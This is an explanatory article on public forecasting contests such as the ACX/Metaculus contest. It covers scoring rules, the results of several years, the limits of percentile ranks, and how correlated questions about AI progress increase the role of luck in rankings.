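# Applying forecasting-contest methods to predictions of advanced AI capabilities

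## How does a public forecasting contest work?

In a forecasting contest, people estimate the probability of each future event on a list, and organisers later rank them by how well their estimates matched what happened. Researchers run formal tournaments to study human judgement. Informal public contests let anyone enter. A well-known one grew out of Astral Codex Ten (ACX), the blog of Scott Alexander, who had been publishing his own predictions each winter. Every January, thousands of readers now answer a shared set of a few dozen questions about elections, wars, prices and artificial intelligence.

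Organisers usually give each entrant a percentile rank, which is the share of other entrants whom that person outscored. They also usually compare individuals with a consensus forecast, which combines many forecasts, typically by taking their mean or median. Both practices could help people decide whom to believe about the future of AI.

### From question to ranking

Contest questions need precise wording. Alexander's call for 2026 questions, *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, gives the example of replacing "Will Congress do a good job?", which is too vague, with a question about whether its approval rating will be above 40% on 1 December 2026. A still better version names the polling tracker and specifies its first update after that date.

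Questions about AI also need precise rules for deciding the answer. Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (2026) concerns Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks on which people score AI systems) of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. The question specifies which web page and column will determine the answer and when to check them, about 5 p.m. Eastern time. If models tie, the one that reached the top score first wins.

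An entrant answers each question with a probability forecast, the chance from 0 to 100% that the event will happen. Alexander's 2023 contest had fifty questions and accepted answers from 1 to 99% (*2023 Prediction Contest*). Most people played in Blind Mode. They could not look at prediction markets or other people's answers, and they could research each question for at most five minutes, the same limit as in 2022. Alexander expected the whole form to take thirty to sixty minutes. A second track, Full Mode, removed Blind Mode's restrictions and let players use the anonymised Blind Mode answers.

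Forecasts are then due by a deadline, so that late entrants can't take their answers from the news. The forecasting platform Metaculus has overseen the contest since the 2024 edition, and its *ACX 2024 Prediction Contest* (2024) describes the procedure. Entrants could revise their forecasts until just before midnight, Pacific time, on 21 January, when Metaculus took a snapshot of every standing forecast. It hid the consensus until 1 February so that nobody could copy it. Entrants could keep updating through the year, but only the snapshot counted towards the ranking. *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* announced the same arrangement with a deadline of 17 January.

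Everyone then waits for resolution, the ruling on how each question turned out, which follows criteria fixed in advance. In 2023 Alexander made the rulings himself, according to Metaculus' *ACX 2023 Prediction Contest* (2022). Some questions are removed during the contest. For example, Metaculus removed one about a crewed flight towards the moon in 2024 when NASA announced in January that the mission would not fly that year.

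Finally, the organisers score every forecast, add up each person's scores and rank people by their totals. The rule for unanswered questions has changed over the years. In 2022 a blank counted as Alexander's own forecast, and in 2023 it earned an average score. In 2024 Metaculus summed scores only over the questions a person had answered, so a blank added nothing.

Entrants have very little at stake. They don't lose money on bad forecasts, and nobody has to act on what they predict. Sam Marks, who ran the 2022 contest with Eric Neyman, suggested a real-money market to anyone who wanted more than "fake internet points". For 2023, Alexander planned at least four prizes of $500, one of them for an entrant picked at random. The pool reached $10,000 with Metaculus' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest* (2025), but according to *Open Thread 419* on Alexander's blog, the top finishers got only about $100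 each. Still, even a small prize for coming first can tempt people to gamble.

### Scoring a forecast

Metaculus asked, *In 2023 will OpenAI release GPT-4?* The question resolved yes because OpenAI released the language model in March 2023. Suppose three people had answered it with probabilities of 10%, 30% and 80%.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no:

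Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. If the event happens, the forecaster who said 10% scores (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81, the one who said 30% scores 0.49, and the one who said 80% scores 0.04. Answering 50% scores 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so the first two would do better with that answer.

The log score uses only the probability that a person gave to what actually happened:

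log score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A perfect forecast scores 0 and everything else is negative, so higher is better. The peer score is a forecaster's log score minus the average log score of the others on the same question, and Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* multiplies the difference by 100:

peer score = 100 × (own log score − average log score of the others)

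For the 80% forecaster the log score is −0.22 and the other two average −1.75, which gives a peer score of +153.

| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | −2.30 | −159 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | +6 |
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 | +153 |

Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so nobody rises in the rankings by answering easy questions that everyone else also gets right. A forecaster's score also depends on how well the others do. The 30% forecaster favored the wrong outcome but still finished slightly above average because the 10% forecaster did so badly.

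The Brier and log scores differ most on extreme forecasts. If two people forecast 99% and 99.9% for an event that doesn't happen, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 0.998), but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Had the event happened, the 99.9% forecast would have scored less than 0.01 better on the log score. A forecast of 100% that turns out wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, which is why Metaculus accepts only forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. The difference between the scores matters for rare events, where people often disagree over whether the chance is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. Metaculus says it chose the log score partly because one of its main goals is forecasting consequential "tail events", the improbable extremes, and it considers log scores better suited to that.

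### Why honesty pays

Scoring each person by the probability they gave to the right answer would be simpler, but it would reward exaggeration. Suppose someone believes that the chance of a GPT-4 release is 30%. If they report 30%, they expect a score of 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.58. If they report 0% instead, they expect a higher, and therefore better, score of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70.

Under the Brier score the same person expects 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 by saying 30%. Saying 10% raises that to 0.25, and so does saying 50%; saying 0% raises it to 0.30. Lower is better, so honesty wins. The general formula shows why. For someone who believes p and states q,

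expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term comes from the forecaster's own uncertainty about the event, and no answer can reduce it. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when q equals p.

A scoring formula is called a proper scoring rule if stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. The log score is also proper, and so is the peer score on any single question, because the amount it subtracts depends only on other people's forecasts. In a similar example from Metaculus, which uses a log-based scale where answering 50% earns zero, a person who believes an event is 80% likely expects +28 points from answering 80%, +21 from answering 90%, and −34 from answering 99%.

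All of this concerns the average score a person can expect. It does not follow that honesty gives the best chance of finishing first.

### Rank, consensus, calibration and baselines

A person who outscores 450 of the 500 other entrants has a percentile rank of 90. Readers can understand this figure without knowing the scoring rules, which explains much of its appeal.

A contest can list the consensus forecast as another entrant. For the three GPT-4 forecasts, the mean is 40%, with a Brier score of 0.36, and the median is 30%, with a score of 0.49. The three individual scores average 0.45. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. On most questions, a consensus of this kind beats most of the forecasters in it, partly because their errors offset one another.

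Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. Marks pointed out to entrants in 2022 that people can be well calibrated without knowing anything. Someone who picks a team at random in every basketball game of the season and gives it a 50% chance each time will end up almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts won't help anyone predict who will win. Proper scores also reward giving higher probabilities to likelier events, provided those events do happen more often.

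A baseline forecast follows a fixed rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and serves as a comparison for forecasters. A weak baseline can make them look more skilled than they are. In a tournament that Metaculus ran for AI forecasting programs in the second quarter of 2025, 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. Answering 50% on every question would have earned an average Brier score of 0.25, while answering 20% on every question, without reading any, would have earned 0.16. A forecaster who averaged 0.18 on those questions would beat the first baseline but not the second.

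### Where people forecast

Entrants in the ACX contest all answer the same short list of questions by a single date, with roughly the same information. This allows a fairly clean comparison between them, but the contest is poorly suited to following an event as news comes in.

Outside such contests, Metaculus opens new questions throughout the year and lets people revise their forecasts whenever they like. It averages each person's score over the life of a question, so an accurate early forecast counts for more than an accurate one made on the last day. It also pays a group of Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their track records and clear explanations of their reasoning.

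Good Judgment began as the Good Judgment Project, a research project led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It produced the first superforecasters, people picked for top accuracy in earlier tournaments. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell events that would happen from events that would not 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Organisers now use "superforecaster" loosely for people who earned the title in any of several tournaments. Good Judgment Open, the project's public offshoot, takes forecasts from anyone.

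In a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, instead of stating probabilities. The price serves as the consensus, so a contract at 40 cents is meant to represent a 40% chance (Pew Research Center, *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months*, 2026). Traders choose their questions and their stakes, so their profits are harder to compare than contest scores. Manifold uses play money. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading markets, use real money and had a combined $53 billion of trades in July 2026 (Pew Research Center, *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, 2026). Most of the recent growth came from sport. From July 2024 to the spring of 2026, sport, politics and cryptocurrency made up about nine-tenths of the volume on each of these two markets.

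Some entrants are now AI systems. One won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament, in September 2026, and *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* makes AI agents eligible for prizes alongside people.

### What the format takes for granted

A score on one question is weak evidence of skill. The forecaster who said 80% gets a Brier score of 0.04 whether they understood OpenAI's plans or guessed. Contests therefore add up scores on many questions within a year. By one entrant's count in *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective*, 32 yes-or-no questions in the 2025 contest reached a definite answer, which is still not a large sample.

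The questions also need to be independent. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* calls its ranking by summed peer scores "essentially proper", but only for tournaments with enough independent questions, and Metaculus typically changes the weight of a question it finds highly correlated with others. This condition is hard to meet with questions about AI. If progress is faster than people expect, their forecasts of benchmark scores, model releases and automated research can all be wrong together, and ten questions may provide little more information than two or three. Some of the outcomes people most want to know about have never happened, and might not be settled for decades. Which of these practices (the scoring, the percentile ranks and the averaging) would still work without many ordinary, independent, quickly settled questions?

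## What did the informal contests find?

Most ACX questions are ordinary and resolve within a year, so the contests show how ranking and averaging perform under fairly good conditions. Alexander published detailed comparisons for 2022 and 2023, but announced little beyond the winners' names for 2024 and 2025.

### 2022: a small field and a war

Marks and Neyman started with 74 events and graded 71 yes-or-no questions, which 508 people answered. The form showed Alexander's own probability for each event and, where available, those of the blogger Matthew Yglesias and of Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Entrants could use these figures freely, and blanks defaulted to Alexander's, so the 508 entries were not fully independent.

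The organisers used a log-based penalty, on which a perfect forecast scores 0 and answering 50% to every question scores 40.2. According to the results post on Astral Codex Ten (2023), answering 50% throughout would have beaten 11% of the 508 entrants. The winner, Ryan Kupyn, a forecasting researcher at Amazon, scored 25.7, which is a little over a third lower than 40.2.

The simple average of all the entries outscored 84% of the individuals, as did the median superforecaster. The average of the twelve participating superforecasters' entries reached the 97th percentile. Neyman also tried a more elaborate average, which reached the 85th percentile. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/21/22* (2022) explains that this method combined odds instead of probabilities and then moved the result away from Alexander's published forecast, because everyone had already seen that forecast.

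Prediction markets did best, beating 506 of the 508 entrants on the 61 questions for which the organisers had a market price. This was surprising because Alexander had warned in March 2022 that the markets wouldn't get a fair test. Most of the prices came from Manifold, which had barely launched, and many of its markets had only one or two bets and prices far from everyone else's guesses. Alexander later pointed out that traders could research for as long as they wanted, while entrants had five minutes per question. Marks and Neyman thought it more important that traders bet only on subjects they know, whereas the contest encouraged everyone to answer every question. Nobody tested either explanation, and with only 61 questions from a single year, luck may also have contributed.

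Pundits fared worse. Yglesias and Future Perfect never entered, but Alexander roughly estimated, from the questions they had answered, that they were at the 46th and 17th percentiles. He put himself at the 54th.

Comparisons between groups of entrants depended on the measure. On raw scores, liberals beat conservatives and older entrants beat younger ones. Both differences disappeared on percentile ranks, which limit how much a few very bad entries can lower a group's result.

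Kupyn attributed his win partly to one judgement. He thought that other entrants underrated the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that an invasion would also push inflation, share prices and cryptocurrencies away from the consensus. Russia invaded ten days after the contest's deadline, which helped him on several questions. He was trying to maximise his chance of finishing first, and believed that he would have done much worse than the average entrant if Russia had not invaded.

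### 2023: Blind Mode and Full Mode

About 3,300 people answered the 2023 contest's fifty questions in Blind Mode, and 460 entered Full Mode, which had no research limits and was due in February. Astral Codex Ten's *Who Predicted 2023?* (2024) reports almost identical median scores in the two tracks, so the extra time and information apparently did little for the typical entrant. Alexander could not say why. However, most Blind Mode winners were amateurs, while most Full Mode winners were experienced forecasters.

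Alexander worked out where various forecasts would have placed among the entrants:

| Forecast | 2022 percentile | 2023 percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 84th | 70th |
| Average of all entrants | 84th | 95th |
| Average of the superforecasters | 97th | between 95th and 98th |
| Prediction markets (mostly Manifold in 2022, Manifold alone in 2023) | 99.5th | 89th |
| Samotsvety, a forecasting team | – | 98th |
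| Metaculus | – | 99.5th |

Some of these figures need caveats. Organisers use the title "superforecaster" loosely, so the 56 superforecasters of 2023 may have been a less select group than the twelve of 2022. One member of Samotsvety made the team's forecasts and checked them with the others. The team submitted its forecasts late for legal reasons, and Alexander took it on trust that they dated from January. For the markets, he used figures from between their January and February scores, which therefore reflected slightly more recent news than Blind Mode entrants had.

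Alexander was puzzled that Manifold's markets, which averaged about 150 traders each, did worse than the median of 150 randomly chosen entrants. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten suggested that this may have happened because one rich, confident trader can outweigh everyone else in a market. On one 2023 question, a single user held most of the "yes" shares and pushed the price to around 90% for something that didn't happen. Another reader redid the comparison with Manifold's prices at the Blind Mode deadline and found that the median entry narrowly beat Manifold, which beat the mean entry. The crowd's advantage over the market in 2023 is therefore uncertain and may depend on whether the mean or the median is used.

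The scores were also very lopsided. The median was 0, the best 0.275 and the worst −2.185, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 323*. Answering 50% to everything would have slightly beaten the mean score, but a few very low scores can pull the mean well below the median, so this doesn't imply that half the entrants did worse than answering 50%.

The list of winners depended on how the scoring rules were read. Alexander discovered that the rules were ambiguous while emailing people their scores, and in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 320* he named five new winners under the other reading. An entrant called Adam moved from 8th to 1st in Blind Mode. Adam had the best score of anyone who answered all fifty questions, which suggests that the two readings treated blanks differently, though Alexander did not say so. The original Blind Mode winner, Daniel M, a data analyst in Chicago, had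 skipped every question he knew nothing about and credited his success to luck and reading a lot of Twitter.

### How much of a high rank was luck?

One way to separate skill from luck is to see how top entrants do in the next contest. Five of the top fifteen entrants in 2022 entered again in 2023. All five had placed at or above the 97th percentile in 2022, and their average in 2023 was the 88th percentile.

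If the five people who came back had done well the first year by luck alone, they should have fallen to about the 50th percentile in the second. Alexander concluded that most winners have roughly 90th-percentile skill and that luck accounts for the rest of their success. His conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on very little data, and the five who chose to come back may not be typical of the fifteen. His estimate may also be slightly too low, because luck affected the second year's ranks as well, and people near the top can fall further than they can rise.

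A forecaster's rank can change a lot from one year to the next. Alexander rose from the 54th percentile in 2022 to the 88th in 2023, which put him level with the returning winners.

*ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* reports a blogger's results, which were stable across two annual contests but much noisier in quarterly tournaments. He came 138th of 2,087 in the 2024 ACX contest and 218th of 4,557 in 2025, around the 93rd and 95th percentiles. In the quarterly tournaments, he came 552nd of 709 in the first quarter of 2024, ahead of only 22% of the field, and 17th of 1,002 in the second.

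Some people repeatedly finish near the top. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, was 7th in 2022. In 2023 he outscored all but four people across both tracks, and under the second scoring method he won Full Mode. He started with Manifold's prices and the Blind Mode answers of superforecasters, keeping only those superforecasters who had given the S&P 500 share index and Bitcoin each a 30 to 80% chance of rising during the year. He considered anything outside that range unreasonable. He then adjusted the numbers himself, and on six questions his forecast was more than 15 percentage points from the average of his two sources.

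Alexander thought Karger might be one of a few people who can consistently beat Metaculus, but he thought it would take more than one contest to identify them. A reader objected that Full Mode entrants could look up Metaculus' forecasts before submitting their own. Alexander agreed but added that most of these entrants had still failed to beat Metaculus.

### When good forecasters did worse

For each 2023 question, Alexander calculated the average score and the correlation between people's scores on that question and their overall scores. The correlation is usually positive, but on some questions it was negative, which means that people who did better overall tended to do worse on those questions.

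One of these questions asked whether Bitcoin would end the year above $30,000. It started at around $16,500 and finished at about $43,000. The better forecasters were more likely than others to expect Bitcoin to rise, but less likely to expect it to rise that far. Alexander compared this kind of result to a lottery. Sensible forecasters say a particular person will almost certainly not win. If that person does win, they score worse than foolish forecasters, even though they made no mistake.

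Readers suggested other explanations. Good forecasters also did worse on three questions about whether cities would change hands in the war in Ukraine. None of the cities did, which was the unsurprising outcome, but the good forecasters had been less sure of it. One reader checked this against another table of results and got the opposite answer, possibly because the tables covered different tracks. Another reader pointed out that "good" here only means good at these fifty questions. If most of them concern politics, someone who mainly follows the economy will look like a bad forecaster overall but do well on the questions about the economy.

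The three city questions were also linked, because they all depended on whether the front line would move. On average, entrants gave Russia a 33% chance of capturing Zaporizhzhia, and gave Ukraine a 44% chance of capturing Luhansk and a 34% chance of capturing Sevastopol. One reader calculated that the average entrant's forecasts implied a chance of 80% or more that one side or the other would break through, assuming the two sides wouldn't trade cities. Entrants who expected a stalemate gained on all three questions.

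One chance result among fifty questions does little harm to a good forecaster's rank. Several with a shared cause can do much more harm, and Kupyn's win shows that they can also help a forecaster. A sudden advance in AI could have this effect on a contest full of AI questions, and the top ranks might go to people who had always expected sudden advances, with or without good reason.

### 2024 and 2025

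The 2024 contest had about forty questions. Alexander delayed the results while some scores were recalculated, and when he announced winners in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 369*, he gave no percentiles for superforecasters, markets or averages. The first three winners he profiled were a trader who had built explicit models with a friend, an economics student working as a croupier, and an options analyst in London. Two more followed in *Open Thread 370*, one of whom said he had made his forecasts more extreme to win.

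*Open Thread 419* reports 2,975 participants for 2025. The blogger who came 218th counted 4,557, and Metaculus (2025) had already reported more than 3,000 at the start of that year. The count of 4,557 may include people who first forecast after the deadline. The difference affects everyone's percentile rank, which depends on who is counted as an entrant.

Peter Wildeford, who helps lead two research organisations and writes a blog on geopolitics, finished first. He had been 20th in 2022, and in 2023 he was 65th in Blind Mode and 12th in Full Mode. Alexander said that he often relied on Wildeford's blog for his views on geopolitics and that the result suggested readers should too, though Wildeford's repeated high finishes are better evidence for that advice than the win alone.

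In the first year that AI systems were invited to compete, the bots GreeneiBot2 and metac-o1+asknews finished 9th and 11th, both above the 99th percentile.

The community forecast also seems to have done well that year. On the 32 settled yes-or-no questions, the blogger calculated an average Brier score of 0.17 for the community and 0.21 for himself, where lower is better. The community was closer to the truth on 19 of the 32. Answering 50% every time earns 0.25, so a forecaster can outrank about 95% of the field while being only modestly more accurate than that.

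### A smaller contest

Yaron Minsky hosts a yearly forecasting contest whose name plays on "superforecasting". The results of the fourth edition, *Subpar Forecasting, 2024*, list 41 individuals and families, several of them named Minsky. ChatGPT also took part, as did "Averagey McAverageface", an artificial player whose answers were the average of everyone else's.

The contest uses a log score shifted so that answering 50% earns zero:

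score = ln(probability given to the actual outcome) − ln(0.5)

A player's result is their mean score over all questions. The winner scored 0.210, equivalent to giving every actual outcome a probability of 62%. The average player scored 0.073, equivalent to 54%, and beat about 80% of the human entries. That is close to the ACX contest of 2022, where the crowd average beat 84%.

ChatGPT scored 0.077, just ahead of the average player. One of the questions was whether ChatGPT would beat the average player across all the other questions. It correctly predicted that it wouldn't, and the points for that answer moved it ahead of the average.

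Overconfidence was common. Minsky's team estimated how far each person's forecasts should have moved towards or away from 50% to get the best score. Five of the 41 people, including the winner, should have been more confident. Twenty-seven should have been less confident, and eight would have scored better if all their forecasts had been on the other side of 50%. Three people gave nine answers of exactly 0% or 100%. Two of those answers were wrong, so one entrant scored minus infinity.

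### What holds from year to year

The most dependable result across these contests is that an average of many entries beats between 80% and 95% of the entrants. Averages of superforecasters did better still in both years for which Alexander published figures. The order of the other contenders changed. Manifold went from beating nearly everyone to losing, by Alexander's calculation, to the crowd average, and the median superforecaster dropped 14 points.

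It is unclear how much of this reflects real changes in accuracy. The number of entrants grew more than sixfold between 2022 and 2023, so percentiles from the two years rank people against different groups. Entrants in 2022 had also seen Alexander's forecasts, which may have pulled their average towards his middling performance.

Scores depend at least as much on how hard the questions are. In Minsky's contest, 35% of entrants did worse in 2023 than they would have by answering 50% to every question, and half did in 2024. The mean score fell from 0.16 to −0.04. Harder questions seem a more likely explanation than worse forecasting. The blogger's Brier score in 2025 was 0.21 in the ACX contest and 0.12 in a contest run with Vox, where he thought many of the questions were much easier.

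AI questions are only part of the ACX contests, and Alexander's comparisons don't score them separately. When he and Metaculus chose the 2025 questions, they looked for topics everyone could have an opinion on. In Astral Codex Ten's *Try The 2025 ACX/Metaculus Forecasting Contest* (2025), he joked that there would be no "AI benchmark #44523". Choosing such topics probably made for a better contest, but it means a high rank in the contest shows little about how well someone forecasts AI in particular.

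## What does a percentile rank measure, and what does it hide?

A percentile rank alone doesn't show how accurate a person was, or by how much they beat the people below them. Organisers still have a fairly good reason to use it.

### Why contests report ranks

A few very bad forecasts can distort any average of raw scores. Most forecasts receive a small Brier penalty, but a few receive a very large one. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, consider this a poor property for measuring individuals because large errors count for more than their frequency warrants. Log scores are worse in this respect because they have no lower limit.

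Suppose nine of the ten people in group A score 0.2 in a contest where higher is better. The tenth was almost certain about several things that turned out false, and scores −2.2. Everyone in group B scores 0.1. Group A's mean is −0.04, so B looks better, although nine of A's ten members beat everyone in B. If ties count as half, A's average percentile rank is 71 and B's is 29.

Something similar probably happened in the 2022 ACX contest, where differences between political and age groups disappeared when the organisers took Neyman's advice and used ranks. But if one group contains more people who make disastrous forecasts, the raw scores reflect a real difference. Someone choosing whose advice to follow might care more about the risk of a disastrous forecast than about how well the group's typical member forecasts.

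### Good ranks in a bad field

A forecaster can earn a high percentile rank with a poor forecast if most of the others did worse. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly followers of the website AI Digest, forecast AI developments in 2025. The median respondent expected the AI companies OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. A forecast of $20 billion would have been about a third too low, yet still closer than those of at least half the respondents.

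Ranks also hide the size of errors. Two people who gave probabilities of 1% and 0.1% to an event that happened might finish next to each other at the bottom of the table, even though their log scores differ greatly. In the crowded middle, a small difference in score can move someone dozens of places.

This loss matters most for confident forecasts. MacKay (2025) shows in *Who has the best probabilities?* that the log score penalises a small mistake in proportion to 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the true probability. A mistake of the same size is therefore penalised about 25 times as heavily when the true chance is 1% as when it is 50%. People preparing for unlikely disasters need to know which forecasters make such mistakes, and they can't learn this from a table of ranks.

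### Which questions people answer

Suppose one entrant answers 40 questions and beats the average by 5 points on each, while another answers ten and beats it by 15 points on each. The first wins if the organisers add up the points (200 against 150) and the second wins if they average them, and neither rule is obviously wrong.

The Good Judgment Project gave anyone who skipped a question the median score of their peers, which favours people who can tell which questions they would do badly on and skip them. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports that, among 515 of the project's forecasters, those who answered more questions tended to be somewhat less accurate (a correlation of 0.25 between the number of questions and the size of the error). Whether a ranking rewards volume or accuracy can therefore change who ranks highest.

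When people can enter forecasts at any time, their ranks also depend on when they forecast. Himmelstein and colleagues found that average accuracy improved steadily over the last twelve weeks before a question resolved.

### How much luck is left after 100 questions?

Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated contests of 100 yes-or-no questions whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. A forecaster who was typically off by 10 percentage points won 78% of the contests against one who was typically off by 15, and 92% against one who was typically off by 20.

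When 300 forecasters competed, with typical errors spread evenly between 0 and 30 points, the winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate. The very best forecasters never won. They all gave nearly the true probabilities, so their scores were nearly the same. Less accurate forecasters did worse on average, but their scores varied more, and in such a large field a few of them happened to err in the right direction on most questions. When Aldous made the whole field less accurate, so that even the best were off by 15 points, winners came from near the top more often, though still not as often as he thought most people would guess.

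Aldous gives an example with 100 events that each have exactly a 50% chance of happening. A perfect forecaster answers 50% every time and gets a total squared error of 25. Someone who picks 40% or 60% at random for each event should expect 26, which is worse, but has around a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. By the same arithmetic, the chance is about 24% in a contest of 50 questions, the length of the 2023 ACX contest.

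The simulation assumes that errors are independent, both between people and between questions, which Aldous considers unrealistic. People who read the same news tend to be wrong in the same direction. This may weaken the paradox, because fewer of them will differ from the rest in a way that happens to score well. Correlation between questions, however, increases the role of luck in the scores.

### When fifty questions are worth five

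One way to compare two forecasters is to take the difference between their scores on each of N questions and average it. If the differences are independent and each has variance s², the average has variance s²/N, so luck fades as N grows. If every pair of differences has a correlation of r, the variance is larger:

variance of the average = (s²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)r)

A smaller number of independent questions would give the same variance. That number is

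effective number of questions = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With 50 questions and r = 0.2, this is 50/10.8, or about 4.6.

| Correlation r | 20 questions | 50 questions | 200 questions | Upper limit (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 200 | none |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | 14.5 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

When questions are correlated, adding more of them barely helps. At r = 0.2, 50 questions are equivalent to about 4.6 independent ones, and increasing the number to 200 adds only about a quarter of a question. In Aldous' fifty-fifty case, with 4.6 independent questions, the person who answers 40% or 60% at random would have a better than 40% chance of beating the perfect forecaster.

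The value of 0.2 is an illustration, not a measurement. The formula also assumes that every pair of questions is equally linked, but most contests contain a few clusters of closely linked questions and many others that are largely unrelated.

### One bet on the pace of AI

Linked outcomes produce linked score differences when one forecaster predicts faster AI progress than the other on every question. If both hold the same view about the pace of progress, a surprise helps or hurts both of them, and the gap between their scores hardly changes.

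A hypothetical contest has 50 questions about whether AI systems will pass various thresholds within the year. Fast and slow years are equally likely. AI systems have a 72% chance of passing each threshold in a fast year and a 28% chance in a slow one. An optimist answers 70% to every question, and a pessimist answers 30%. The differences between their scores on any two questions then have a correlation of about 0.2, so a common cause doesn't have to be very strong to produce this.

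A third entrant has no idea which kind of year it will be and answers 50% throughout. Without knowing the pace in advance, nobody could do better over the long run:

| Entrant | Expected Brier score, fast year | Slow year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist (70%) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Undecided (50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pessimist (30%) | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.29 |

The undecided entrant is the best forecaster of the three but almost always comes second. Real entrants differ in many other ways, but a contest with questions like these would mostly rank people by how a single bet turned out.

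Measurements of AI systems suggest that real AI questions do share a cause like this, at least for benchmarks. Epoch AI checked how similarly different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means an identical order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for different types. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 across twelve benchmarks. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gave each model a single capability number and found that it predicted benchmark scores well, though some models were clearly better in one area than another.

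None of these figures is an estimate of r, because they compare models' scores, not forecasters'. Much of the agreement comes from newer models being better than older ones at nearly everything, which forecasters already expect. A contest is affected by whether benchmarks beat or miss expectations together.

Studies that remove the general trend come a little closer to that. When Zhu adjusted for release dates, the largest common factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variation fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the sample was too small to be sure the share fell at all. Zhu also reports that when Ryan Kearns adjusted for model size in a different set of models, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In both cases, the benchmarks still seem to move together a good deal. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports an exception, a correlation of just 0.04 between a coding test and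 a test of general knowledge, although some of its comparisons may rest on as few as five models.

It is unclear why benchmark scores move together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations. Models may have one underlying ability that helps with everything, or developers may be working on many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Either would link the questions in a contest, but under the second, the link could break if developers changed their priorities. There are already some signs of this. Several of Anthropic's Claude models were strong at agentic tasks such as operating a computer, but comparatively weak at vision and advanced mathematics.

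Forecasters' predictions also have to reflect their views on the pace of AI progress, as they did in the AI Digest survey. According to Epoch AI, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts for 2025 than people who expected this later. But the two groups' average scores on the benchmark questions were close, and the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.39). The median forecasts were nearly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two, so the results didn't consistently favor either group. If every result had exceeded the median forecast, the same people could have ranked very differently.

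### How long a record does it take?

Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organisers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and pick the top 2%. The Good Judgment Project chose its superforecasters in much the same way. Even with seasons of that length, forecasters' ranks on its leaderboard in one season had correlations of only 0.37 and 0.44 with their ranks in the next.

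Skill looks more stable when researchers split the questions at random. Atanasov and Himmelstein found a correlation of 0.74 between people's accuracy on one random half of their questions and on the other, compared with about 0.45 between seasons. They take this to mean that skill estimates become less reliable with time. The difference may also arise partly because the two halves contain questions from the same months, so someone who guessed right about a war would gain in both. For contests about AI, the correlation between seasons is probably the safer guide.

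The number of questions each person answers also affects how reliable a rank is. In a 2018 tournament, Himmelstein and colleagues compared 326 volunteers' accuracy on the first 94 questions to resolve with their accuracy on the other 94. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.40, depending on the method. These volunteers answered an average of only 14 questions each. Paid forecasters in the next season averaged 55, and their correlation on the simplest measure was 0.54, compared with 0.36 for the volunteers, although the two groups also differed in other ways.

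Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can get more out of the same answers. A simple average treats all questions alike. An item response model estimates each person's skill together with the difficulty of each question and how well it separates strong people from weak ones. For an exam, the usual formula is

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the person's skill, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates people. Someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Someone whose skill is one unit higher has a 73% chance if a = 1 and 95% if a = 3, so a question with a = 3 better distinguishes people whose skill is above its difficulty from those below.

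*An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) adapted the approach to probability forecasts and linked it to proper scoring rules. The models in *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (Merkle and colleagues, 2016) can also compare people who answered different questions at different times, which helps when people skip questions.

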